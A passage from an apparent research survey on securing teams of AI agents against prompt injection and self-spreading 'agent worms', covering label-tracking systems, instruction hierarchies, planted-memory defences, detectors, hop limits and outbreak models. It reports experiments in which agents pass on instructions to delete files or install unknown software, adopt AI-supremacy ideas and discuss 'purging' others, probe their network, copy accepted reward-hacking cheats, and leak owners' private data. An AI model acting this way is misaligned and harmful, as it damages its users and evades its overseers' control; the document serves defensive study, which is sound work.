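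*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a different approach, a small programming language for agents called LLMbda. Its programs can open a separate conversation for reading untrusted text, much like an APPA branch. They can also raise the label of a chosen value with a command called *endorse*, and an auditor can find each use of the command by searching the program. The researchers' test agent, Randori, writes its endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside text. It tests the plan in a simulated bank until the plan works, so that error messages from the real bank can't influence a second attempt.

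LLMbda comes with a computer-checked proof that labels follow data through every program in the language. Roughly, untrusted inputs can't change trusted outputs, although they can affect whether a run finishes. The proof doesn't cover values that a program has endorsed. Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in CaMeL's tracking that such a proof rules out. For instance, CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text.

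### Tests on one agent and on several

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for teams of agents. It tracks labels through a graph of all the agents' tasks, messages and tool calls. The seven labels record risks, such as reading a password or sending data outside, instead of levels of trust. The system holds any irreversible action until it has checked the whole path that led to it. If one agent reads a password, a second rewrites it and a third tries to email it to an outside address, each step may look harmless, but the whole path reveals that a password is being sent outside.

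| System | Agents tested | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | One | None | 41% to 59% |
| LLMbda | One | 2 of 1,296 | 65% to 75% |
| APPA | One, with branches | None of 1,320 | 64% to 91% |
| Multi-CaMeL | Several, in a hierarchy | 0.0% | Fewer than without it, but the gap is small for the strongest models |
| SafeFlow | Several, in workflows of 3 to 10 nodes | 12.7% | 89% to 92% |

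The rows don't rank the systems, because the tasks, attacks and models differ. The completion rates are for runs without attacks, except APPA's.

Two-thirds of the attacks in the LLMbda test needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have included, so planning ahead would have stopped them without labels. LLMbda resisted the attack in 421 of the remaining 423 runs, where the labels mattered more.

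APPA's 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, although half of them used prompts that encouraged the agent to follow instructions in what it read. In comparison runs without APPA's protection, attacks succeeded 30% to 69% of the time. Two configurations of FIDES let through up to 35% of attacks in the same tests. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured it themselves and left out several restrictions the office tasks required.

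SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Some attacks still succeed partly because a language model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs what each agent was doing, so the fixed rules can be applied to wrong information. Attacks designed to hide the path succeeded 21% to 25% of the time. The tests also show that sharing labels between agents helps, since the attack success rate rose to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could be shared.

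Only the multi-CaMeL and SafeFlow tests followed harmful content from one agent to the next, and most of the SafeFlow tests used a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts. The attacks were designed to cause a particular action, not to copy themselves over many hops. The results therefore show that labels can stop an infected agent from doing damage, but the tests didn't measure whether an outbreak would die out.

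### The cost in usefulness

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks with its rules on, depending on the kind of work, while the unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, recovered some of the loss on travel bookings, raising FIDES from 41% to 68%. Planning mistakes caused some refusals. In one Slack task, the agent looked up a list of channels it didn't need, and the list lowered the agent's label.

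*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES by showing the model the labels and rules, so it can plan with them in mind. An agent that knows a release needs label 2 can finish it before opening the mail. The design in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly lets a sub-agent use tools until it reads something untrusted, whereas a quarantined reader never has tools.

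Planning ahead doesn't help when the user's request depends on untrusted instructions. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, turning on its rules reduced the completion rate from 67% to 37.5%. Randori did better, partly because it has a command to endorse the file as trusted. Without that command, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

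Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmarks miss much of the usefulness agents lose under these defences. Most test tasks state everything in the user's request, so a defence can ignore what the agent reads and still score well. They built a benchmark of tasks that depend on the agent's surroundings, such as following a configuration file, and tried eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once, and some that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent.

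### False data without a command

Both successful attacks on LLMbda targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent followed the user's instruction but paid the wrong bill. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocked this attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill.

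Restricting messages to fixed fields doesn't ensure that their contents are true. An invoice for 4,800.00 fits the accounting agent's form whether or not the company owes the money. The company needs to check invoices against a record the sender can't change, such as the company's purchase order, and a person should look at any that don't match. When the coding agent receives a bug report, it can try to reproduce the fault before changing anything.

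A false value can still spread between agents. If a customer reports the wrong version number, the mail-reading agent may pass it to the coding agent, which may waste time on the wrong code and repeat the number in its summary. But the number contains no instruction to contact anyone else, so the agents pass it on only in the course of their ordinary work.

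## Warning and training models to resist other agents

Fixed fields work well for invoices, but the coding agent sometimes needs the customer's own description of a bug, and its model then has to distinguish symptoms from instructions. Developers can try to improve this judgement with warnings in the model's standing instructions, tags on text from other agents, training, or invented memories of refusing a bad request. An owner can add a warning to a file in a minute, without changing the harness. In tests, these methods have provided anywhere from almost no protection to almost complete protection.

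### Tags on other agents' messages

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, started each message with a tag naming the agent that sent it, so that the receiving model could distinguish the message from the user's words. Their agents worked in sequence and ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tag alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%, probably because it identified the sender without giving the model a reason to treat the sender's instructions differently.

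Tags worked much better when combined with another defense. 3% of attacks succeeded when the tag was paired with an instruction never to alter the user's request, and none succeeded when it was paired with a special symbol that marked agents' text. The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack to it.

Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and cautioned that automatically generated ones could get past such defences. Later work supports this concern. Pulipaka and colleagues warned models against saving false memories, but the warning lost most of its effect once they adapted the attack.

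GPT-4o, the better model, ignored hostile text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but when it followed such text, it carried out and copied the instructions more accurately.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained models on artificial conflicts so that higher-ranking instructions would override lower-ranking ones. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the ranking as

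system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The system level holds the standing instructions, the history holds the earlier conversation, and the tool level holds everything that tools return, including web pages and emails. If a web page contradicts the user's request, the model should follow the user.

To apply the ranking, the model first has to recognise that a text contains an instruction, and whether it does can depend on the task. Suppose someone emails the user to ask for the project plan. If the user wants a summary of the email, the request is only material to summarise. If the user wants the agent to deal with the email, the model has to treat the same sentence as an instruction and check it against its rules.

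Messages from other agents have no obvious place in the ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that models learn a fixed set of roles during training. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). If the harness delivers the mail-reading agent's message in the user role, the coding agent's model may treat it as if it came from the head of engineering. If the message arrives as a tool result, a well-trained model may ignore it even when the request is legitimate.

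Explaining the ranking of instructions in the prompt is a poor substitute for training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites one benchmark in which such explanations helped little when instructions conflicted, and another in which models responded more to social signs of authority than to the official ranking. Newer training methods reward a model for resolving conflicts correctly, or mark each piece of text's priority in the numerical form the model processes.

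Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would obey a hostile line in OpenClaw's SOUL.md or AGENTS.md, because text in those files has the highest rank, above the user's own requests. A company that relies on this training still needs to write-protect those files.

### Planted memories and the cost of suspicion

Wary agents may also be less willing to help one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents began an ordinary research task, the researchers sent one of them a hostile message meant to make the team destroy equipment. They used 12 such messages and five OpenAI models from 2024.

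One defence was a general instruction to watch for attacks. The other, which the researchers called a vaccine, was a false memory of refusing a bad request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. Each defence also had an active version in which the agent alerted its colleagues. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted.

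| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Instruction to be wary | 13% | 52% |
| Instruction to be wary and alert others | 12% | 61% |
| Memory of refusing | 17% | 88% |
| Memory of refusing and alerting others | 10% | 88% |

The instructions roughly halved the number of successful attacks but made agents reject many harmless requests. On average, the planted memories did not have this side effect. This may be because an example shows the model what a bad request looks like, while a general instruction makes anything unusual seem suspicious.

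The averages combine very different results from different models. The instruction to be wary and alert others cut the share of harmless requests accepted by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from 92% to 17%. The same instruction raised the rate of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 14% to 33%. GPT-4o mini failed in half of its runs with or without the memory of a simple refusal.

Each attack figure in the table comes from 180 runs, too few to rank the defences that scored between 10% and 13%. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, because most of the software company's messages are routine. But the problem persists in newer models, as Wang, Tu and colleagues found when they told OpenClaw agents to be cautious.

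### Persuasion in a team of six

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studied what spreads between agents through persuasion alone. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it. A mind virus can be an agent worm with a concrete task, or just a belief.

The first experiment put six agents on a shared coding project. One carried a mind virus in its system prompt and could only message the others. After each agent's 30 turns, the other five received a warning that their contexts were about to be erased and had a last chance to write in their memory files. Another model scored those notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, which meant they clearly promoted the idea.

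The researchers tried two mostly harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. They had a language model write and revise the infected agent's prompt over about nine generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

The harmless ideas spread in nearly every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and discussed "purging" other agents that had not joined. Truly harmful actions were rare, but in 1 of 20 trials agents probed the network around their test environment.

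The shape of the network also had a large effect on adoption. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could then reach the rest, because that second agent usually failed to pass the idea on. The researchers had developed the prompts on a fully connected team, so prompts written for the narrower network might have done better. Still, the result supports using the one-way folders described earlier.

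### A chain of agents with erased contexts

The second experiment tested whether a mind virus could survive many hops from agent to agent. An infected agent met one clean agent, and each had 10 turns to exchange messages and use its own computer. The harness then erased both contexts, so newly infected agents had only their files to remind them of the idea when they met clean ones. As in OpenClaw, each agent had a SOUL.md file it could edit.

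Some beliefs lasted for 10 hops, but many changed along the way. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the software the agents ran on. The infection kept spreading after the original idea had faded, because agents passed on whatever remained.

Instructions to take an action were more stable. The researchers developed four, which told agents to:

- save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency
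- alter the tool that records code changes
- delete a user's files
- install software from an unknown source.

All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt to develop a fifth, for stealing secrets, failed on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

Infected agents spread the instruction more often when they stored it in SOUL.md. About 88% of them did so, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rest used other files and succeeded in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they didn't try to pass the instruction on after their contexts were gone. Write-protecting SOUL.md would therefore have blocked the most effective storage location but left other files available.

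Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even when the researchers put the instruction in its own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as vulnerable to these instructions as the much smaller Haiku. A model's resistance to one kind of hostile text is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to another.

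Agents with no task or defined role were more easily infected. Those with coding work often became absorbed in it and forgot to pass the instruction on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the meetings as part of a social network.

### The warning that stopped the spread

The researchers then added a short paragraph to the target agents' SOUL.md, warning them that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. They told the agents to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. None of the four instructions spread to agents with this warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction from its files.

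To see whether an attacker could get round the warning, the researchers developed new versions of the attack over 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 versions got past the first hop, and the best made that hop in about 5% of attempts. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the attack on. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attack might work, such as one that persuades the model to ignore its system prompt.

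Not every agent would need the warning to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected agent meets *m* others and infects an unwarned one with probability *p*, and that a share *w* of all agents has a warning that always works. The outbreak shrinks if

*mp*(1 − *w*) < 1,  or *w* > 1 − 1/(*mp*)

With *p* = 0.55 and five meetings, about 64% of agents need the warning, assuming agents meet at random. In the three-agent company, it is easier to warn all three agents.

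### Why the rules failed against AgentWorm

Even the strictest written rules gave much weaker protection against AgentWorm. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Papadopoulos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the warning covers | Requests to do something and pass it on | Outside commands and changes to the agent's own files |
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the hardest test | MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 |
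| How the instruction arrives | Messages | Messages, web pages and skills |
| Chances to persuade the agent | One meeting of 10 turns | Up to three attempts of eight turns each |
| Success despite the warning | 0% | 37% |

The routes explain only part of the gap. AgentWorm still succeeded in 35% of 60 trials under the strictest rules when it arrived only as a message. It also had more chances to persuade each agent, and repetition had already worked against some of these models.

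The content of the warning probably mattered more. Installing a tool or updating a file can look like ordinary work, but an agent worm also has to get its host to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents about that feature. None of the rules in the AgentWorm test mentioned it, so an agent could mistake the worm for a routine set-up step.

The models' training is another likely cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated self-spreading instructions as harmful without any warning, and Haiku may have needed only a reminder. None of the models in the AgentWorm test came from the same developer as these two.

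The third difference is where the hostile text was when the model judged it. AgentWorm was stored in AGENTS.md, beside the safety rules. In the chain experiment, the warned agents started clean and received the instruction in a message from a stranger. They didn't store it, so the hostile text was never in the same file as the warning. Sonnet's refusal to obey its own SOUL.md shows that not every model obeys text just because it is in a trusted file, but a company shouldn't assume that a warning will cure an agent that is already infected.

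No experiment has separated these causes. Researchers could test them directly by giving AgentWorm's targets the paragraph about self-spreading ideas, before infection in some cases and after it in others.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also don't report measuring how the warning affected ordinary work. For example, the head of engineering might ask the coding agent to stop using a faulty software package and to tell the release agent to do the same. This request fits the warning's description of a mind virus. The coding agent can follow it safely only if the harness has confirmed who sent it.

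### The search for real outbreaks

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for one cryptocurrency token, which halved the number. A search for phrases about reposting, changing an agent's files or ignoring earlier instructions left about 35,000 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

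The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, unusual names or wording. In several groups of posts that at first looked like outbreaks, one or a few accounts had written nearly all the posts. In the clearest case, agents received an invitation to post in a particular forum, save that instruction in their memories and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate produced most of the activity. A few other agents did as the invitation asked, but activity soon faded after the seven accounts stopped, and there was no sign that the invitation had spread from those few agents to others.

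A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular among people, who may have told their agents to join. Other agents wrote fewer than 10 of the posts containing its installation instructions.

The search would have missed attempts that used none of the chosen phrases or that spread through private messages. But the result agrees with a laboratory test on a copy of Moltbook, where the same development method produced no text that kept spreading through posts. Other posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less. Only a version that also used conventional malware to overwrite SOUL.md had moderate success.

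### Bias without an order

All the mind viruses above openly asked agents to do or believe something. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could influence others without mentioning the subject. The method relied on the fact that a preference for a particular number can make a language model favour an unrelated idea. In one model, for instance, liking a certain three-digit number made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

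The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and share its enthusiasm. Each agent then talked only to the next in line. Afterwards, the researchers asked all six about their favourite animal. They discarded conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

When the numbers were linked to lions, the first agent named a lion 20 times as often, on average, as agents did after similar conversations about random numbers. For the sixth agent, the ratio was 2.1. Across ten animals, the effect was statistically significant in nearly all cases with the first three agents, but for only three animals with the sixth agent.

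The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers chose some numbers that made the model answer factual questions more accurately and others that made it less accurate. On average, accuracy differed between the two groups by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Talking about any of these numbers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 79% to between 71% and 75%.

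These were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attacker controlled the first agent's system prompt. The experiment shows a gap in two common defences, though it doesn't show that anyone could use this method to make an agent publish software. A filter that reads messages finds only a harmless number, and rewording the messages doesn't help if the number remains. Using different models for different agents should weaken the effect, because the link between a number and an idea is specific to each model.

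### Cheating by example

Bad behaviour can also spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

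Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing another agent's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No message told them to copy the cheat. The record gave them a method that worked, and the "accepted" label suggested that the team allowed it.

One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

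Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early enough. After a colleague posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

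Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% without warnings, but ended at 12% when honest agents issued warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of this difference, because in a separate test, seeing six honest colleagues fail led 14% of agents to cheat.

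Agents cheated less often after losing their context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued in the same conversation, they cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

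### Defences that don't look for commands

A colleague's code contains no hostile instructions for a filter to catch, and a warning about requests to pass things on doesn't apply to it. Taint marks don't help either if every agent and file involved belongs to the company, because there is no outside text to mark. Permission limits still work, since they restrict what an agent can do regardless of its reason.

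At the software company, ten copies of the coding agent might share a record of accepted changes. If one gets a change accepted by switching off a failing security check, the others may learn to do the same. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before that. The company could also start each task in a new context and show agents only the changes relevant to that task.

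An outsider would find it hard to run a botnet this way, because an example can spread a shortcut among agents that face the same problem but can't easily give them a new target the next day. The shortcut could still do lasting damage if it weakens a check that protects the company from other attacks.

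## Reviewing instructions and limiting how far they spread

An agent worm has to send an instruction at every hop, so the software that delivers messages can hold the instruction, count its hops or slow it down. These controls don't work when an agent copies another agent's shortcut, because there is no message to intercept.

### Five cases from a platform of 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and handle their owners' money. The platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use their tools, and removed their access to some tools if other agents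 voted their reputation down.

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message presented as a game. It asked for private data from the owner's wallet and told the agent to pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did both, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message returned to the first agent after six hops, and it circulated for more than 12 minutes before the agents reached their action limits. By then the agents had made more than 100 model calls, which their owners paid for. The wait between forum posts did not help, because the agents passed the message on directly.

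In the second, the attacker got a reputable agent to post a false warning about another agent, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, and others invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and no activity on the platform led back to it. If the 30-minute wait between posts had also applied to comments, those 108 comments would have taken the agent more than two days.

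In the third attack, the attacker registered three agents under official-sounding names and had them pose as co-auditors. Each contacted victims about the same invented audit and named the other two as able to confirm it. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and a summary of each conversation. Another agent added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. Some agents refused, and one remarked that agreement among several agents is not a credential.

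The fourth attack concealed where a request came from. The attacker wanted personal details that one agent held for its owner, so it asked a second agent to befriend the first and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, so the text contained no trace of the attacker. Within five messages, the first agent had disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

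A few agents also became cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The agents in OpenAI's escaped swarm seem to have been less vigilant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it.

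All five are case studies without success rates, so they don't show how often such attacks work or how much the warnings helped. The Microsoft Research researchers propose hop limits, rate limits and quarantine, but of these they tested only the existing limit on actions, which ended the relay.

### Instructions worth holding

A review gate is a point where the harness holds an instruction until something other than the receiving agent approves it. The software company would stop its agents' work if it held every message they exchange, so it should hold only those whose effects would outlast the current task or reach beyond it. The volumes in this table are guesses for a small company.

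| Instruction | Example | Volume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a stored rule | Take build settings from a new website | A few a month | A person |
| New or changed skill | A package for compressing files | A few a month | A fixed check of its hash and signature, then a person |
| Request for more authority | The mail-reading agent asks to publish | A few a week | The principal whose authority it would use |
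| Request to pass something on | Stop using a faulty package and tell the others | A few a day | A fixed check of the sender, then a person if the sender is unknown |
| Report in fixed fields | A version number and an error code | Hundreds a day | A fixed check |
| Free text | A customer's description of a bug | Hundreds a day | Nobody in advance, though a model may watch for signs of spread |

On Microsoft's platform, the first gate would have held the text that one agent added to its system prompt, and the fourth was designed for messages like the relay. Neither gate would have held the false accusation, because it began as an ordinary forum post.

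A fixed check compares details of an instruction, such as its sender, hash or permission, with a list. It gives the same answer every time and can't be persuaded by hostile text. But it can't judge whether a new rule written in plain language is sensible, so a person or a model has to read the rule.

### How often reviewers are wrong

A second model can read every message, but it misses many attacks. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting an attack as it spreads through a team of agents. It tested them on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs. The table gives the results for teams built with AutoGen.

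| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that read single messages | 28% to 36% | 20% to 25% |
| Model that reads one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Model that reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Model that reads the whole run | 71% | Not applicable |
| Detectors that map messages between agents | 62% to 65% | 48% to 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

A model that read one turn at a time missed more than half of the attacks. Reading the whole run worked better, but that was possible only after the run had ended.

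CASPIAN, the team's own detector, looks at influence instead of wording. For each pair of agents, it estimates how well one agent's activity predicts what the other does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tool results and other actions, and combines the estimates in a matrix. The matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

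*g* = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

The gap stayed wide during ordinary teamwork but shrank by 59% to 85% during attacks, depending on the type of attack, as separate patterns of influence merged. CASPIAN raises an alarm immediately if the change is abrupt enough. Otherwise it monitors for about 1/*g* turns, where *g* is the gap, so a gap of 0.2 means waiting about five turns.

The detector wrongly flagged about eight of the 169 harmless scenarios for each framework, so the 5% false-alarm rate could be quite different in a company with other kinds of work. The detector's developers also ran the comparison.

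A model that relies on another agent's account can make worse decisions than one that reads the original instruction. *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which worker agents reported to a manager, while attackers hid harmful requests in plausible professional stories. Over 42,000 trials, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable. Using a more capable model for the agents below the reviewer may therefore make the reviewer's decisions worse. A reviewing model should see the original instruction with its provenance record, have no tools, and be able to answer only "approve" or "hold".

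A human reviewer can ask the head of engineering whether the company wants a new rule, but reviewers tire when they have many requests to approve. One OpenClaw owner complained of spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, which would be 80 to 120 decisions at 15 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues collected 14 public reports of faults in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, an owner chose to always allow a single harmless command, and the system then allowed the shell itself, which can run almost anything. Each approval should cover one exact text or action, and a company that finds this too slow is probably holding too many of them for review.

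None of these reports measures how often a tired person approves a hostile instruction, and Motwani only assumed a rate in tests with a simulated user. Agents can also pass bad information to their owners, as some did on Microsoft's platform by forwarding invented security alerts. The gate should therefore show the reviewer the source of an instruction as the harness recorded it, beside the agent's own account.

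Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 39% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss 15% of attacks. If they are copies of one model reading the same text, they may both miss nearly the full 39%. For voting, a classical result on unreliable computers guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. Yang and colleagues point out that this limit means little unless the system controls who may join. Without that control, an attacker could quickly register enough co-auditors to exceed it.

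### A hop count that survives rewording

Internet packets carry a counter that stops them from circling forever. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero. Messages between agents could carry a similar counter, but an agent, unlike a router, may rewrite what it forwards. In Microsoft's fourth case, the second agent composed a new message, so a count written in the text of the original message would have disappeared.

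The harness therefore has to keep the count outside the text. It gives each incoming item a number, starting at zero for anything from outside. If the items in an agent's context have counts *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, everything the agent sends to another agent gets

*h* = 1 + max(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ)

The wording does not affect the count. If an agent saves a note, the harness stores the count in the note's provenance record and restores it when an agent loads the note.

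Suppose the company allows three hops. A customer's email reaches the mail-reading agent with a count of zero. That agent's bug report to the coding agent has a count of one, the coding agent's change summary has a count of two, and the release agent's note has a count of three. The mail reader can load that note and tell the customer about the fix. But if it then tried to send the coding agent a message from the same context, that message would have a count of four, so the harness would block it and keep the instruction from circulating through the agents again.

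Ordinary work also uses up hops. Fixing a complicated bug might take several exchanges between two agents, and after three of them the harness would block even a harmless question. The count can restart when a person approves the next message or when a fixed check reduces that message to harmless fields. If an agent could reset the count itself, an attacker could instruct it to do so.

A limit of three would have stopped Microsoft's relay from reaching two of its six victims, but the other four would still have given away their owners' data. The count works only where one operator controls every harness or delivers every message. An agent at another company can receive a message with a count of three and send it on as new, which resets the count, so any message that comes back from outside needs to be treated with suspicion again.

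### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues projected how their worm, AgentWorm, might spread among 40,000 agents, which is roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. In each cycle, every infected agent contacts *k* others and infects each with probability *p*. Owners clean up a share *c* of the infected agents, which can then be reinfected.

At the start, almost every agent that an infected one contacts is clean. One infected agent has therefore become 1 + *kp* by the end of a cycle, of which clean-up leaves (1 − *c*)(1 + *kp*). The outbreak dies out if this is below one:

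(1 − *c*)(1 + *kp*) < 1,  or *p* < *c* / ((1 − *c*)*k*)

If each agent has five contacts per cycle and owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, the infection dies out only if the chance of infection per contact is below about 1%. If owners clean up half of infections, the chance has to be below 20%. AgentWorm succeeded in 63% of trials, which is above both limits. In the projection, the infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents with 5% clean-up and at 37% to 58% with 50% clean-up, depending on the model the agents use.

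Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up alone can't prevent widespread infection. Their two clean-up rates support this, but by the same formula, clean-up would be enough at any rate *c* > *kp*/(1 + *kp*). At *p* = 0.63, owners would have to clean up 76% of infected agents per cycle with five contacts, 56% with two and 39% with one. Few owners could manage 76% every few minutes, but 39% per cycle is more realistic if the cycles are longer.

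Review lowers *p*, the chance of infection. If a model caught 61% of hostile messages, the rate for the model that read ten turns, *p* would fall from 63% to 24%. That is still too high to stop the spread, whether owners clean up 5% or half of the infections. At CASPIAN's 87%, *p* would fall to about 8%, which is low enough if owners clean up half of the infections but not if they clean up 5%. This is only an illustration, because Venkatesh and colleagues counted attacks caught per run, not per message.

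The projection assumes that any agent is equally likely to contact any other. It also assumes that an agent that has refused the worm ten times is as easy to infect as before, and that owners change no settings after cleaning up an infection. Real owners would probably do better. But the projection is too optimistic in one respect, because the 63% includes only trials in which the agent also executed the attacker's command. Averaged over the five models, agents passed the worm on in 73% of trials.

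A hop limit puts a ceiling on the number of infections that follow from one message. If each infected agent passes the instruction to *k* others once, the expected number of infected agents after *h* hops, including the first, is

1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … + (*kp*)ʰ

For five contacts, *p* = 0.63 and three hops, this is 1 + 3.15 + 9.92 + 31.26, or about 45 agents.

| Hop limit | Five recipients each | Two recipients each | One recipient each |
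|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Two | 14.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Three | 45.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Five | 453.9 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

Cutting the number of recipients from five to two reduces the spread more than cutting the hops from three to two. The totals also depend on each agent sending the instruction in only one cycle. An infected agent that keeps the instruction can contact five new agents in the next cycle, and those messages have the same hop count as the first batch. In a large population with a three-hop limit, the expected total after ten cycles would be about 4,200. The harness therefore also needs to limit how many agents one agent may contact after reading the same outside text. Counting identical messages wouldn't work, because the agent can reword them.

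### Slower messages and fewer connections

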